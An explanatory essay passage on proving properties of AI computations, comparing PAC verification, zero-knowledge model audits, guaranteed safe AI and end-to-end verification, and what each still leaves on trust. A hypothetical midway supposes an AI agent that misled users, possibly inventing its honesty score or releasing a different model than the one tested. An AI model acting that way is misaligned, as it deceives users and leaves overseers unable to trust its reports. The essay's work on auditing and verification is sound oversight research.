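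The same reasoning would apply to AI training if someone could prove the right property of the finished model. The objective, the data and the seed would become inner parts, and nobody would need to know whether they were good choices. PAC verification already works this way, since the hospital doesn't care how the company found its threshold. An outer specification for an honest model, though, would have to define honesty in every situation the model might meet, and nobody has written one.

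### When replacing one choice with another is progress

Each of these methods proves something that people previously had to take on trust, but each also depends on a new choice that it doesn't prove right. Proving that choice right would need another specification. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) tries to avoid the need for a written specification by training a verifier on labelled examples to question a more capable prover, but the verifier's judgments then depend on those of whoever labelled the examples.

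This regress means that proof alone can't establish that a computation was the right one, but replacing "right" with something checkable can still help. A replacement is useful if it is shorter than the original, changes less from one use to the next, or is easier to test. It can also be worse than the original, as with some formal theorems that depend on thousands of lines of definitions hardly anyone has checked.

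| Method | What people no longer have to trust | What they have to trust instead | When the exchange is progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC verification | The prover's data and training method | The error measure, the class of rules and the source of test examples | The verifier can sample the cases it will really face, and users agree on what counts as an error |
| ZkAudit and OATH | The company's account of a hidden model | The chosen property, its threshold and the audit data | The property is short and public, and the data are independent of the model |
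| Guaranteed safe AI | The AI system's own choice of safe actions | The world model and the safety specification | The surroundings are stable, and sensors or experiments can expose a wrong assumption |
| End-to-end verification | The inner parts and their specifications | The outer specification and the description of the hardware | The outer specification is much shorter than the inner ones it replaces |

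A short criterion can still be disputed. People may never agree on the threshold θ in OATH, even though it is a single number, but they can argue about it in public more easily than about millions of hidden weights.

### Whether checked execution leaves validation untouched

A proof of execution can help with validation because, in practice, people investigate whether a model is any good by ruling things out, and a proof can rule out several things at once. It doesn't validate the model by itself, since the same proof verifies a run whatever purpose the run was meant to serve.

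Suppose the AI agent's model scored 91 for honesty and then misled its users. The agent may have invented the score, trained on undeclared data, or released a different model from the one it tested, or the benchmark may not measure honesty. If these were the only explanations and a critic thought them equally likely, the critic would give the benchmark a 25 percent chance of being at fault. Proofs of the training, the score and the released model's identity would rule out the first three explanations, so the critic would know the benchmark was at fault, even though the proofs contain no information about honesty.

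A commitment also lets people check the same model later for properties they hadn't thought of before. With ZkAudit, they can ask for a new proof about the same weights and data, and the company can't secretly substitute a model that it has since repaired. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes audits in secure hardware that let outsiders confirm which model an auditor tested and under what conditions.

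Proofs of execution are most useful to outsiders. A hospital that buys a model from an unfamiliar company may doubt that the company trained the model as claimed, reported its score accurately, or delivered the same model. Until the hospital can settle those doubts, it can't tell whether a bad result means the design was wrong.
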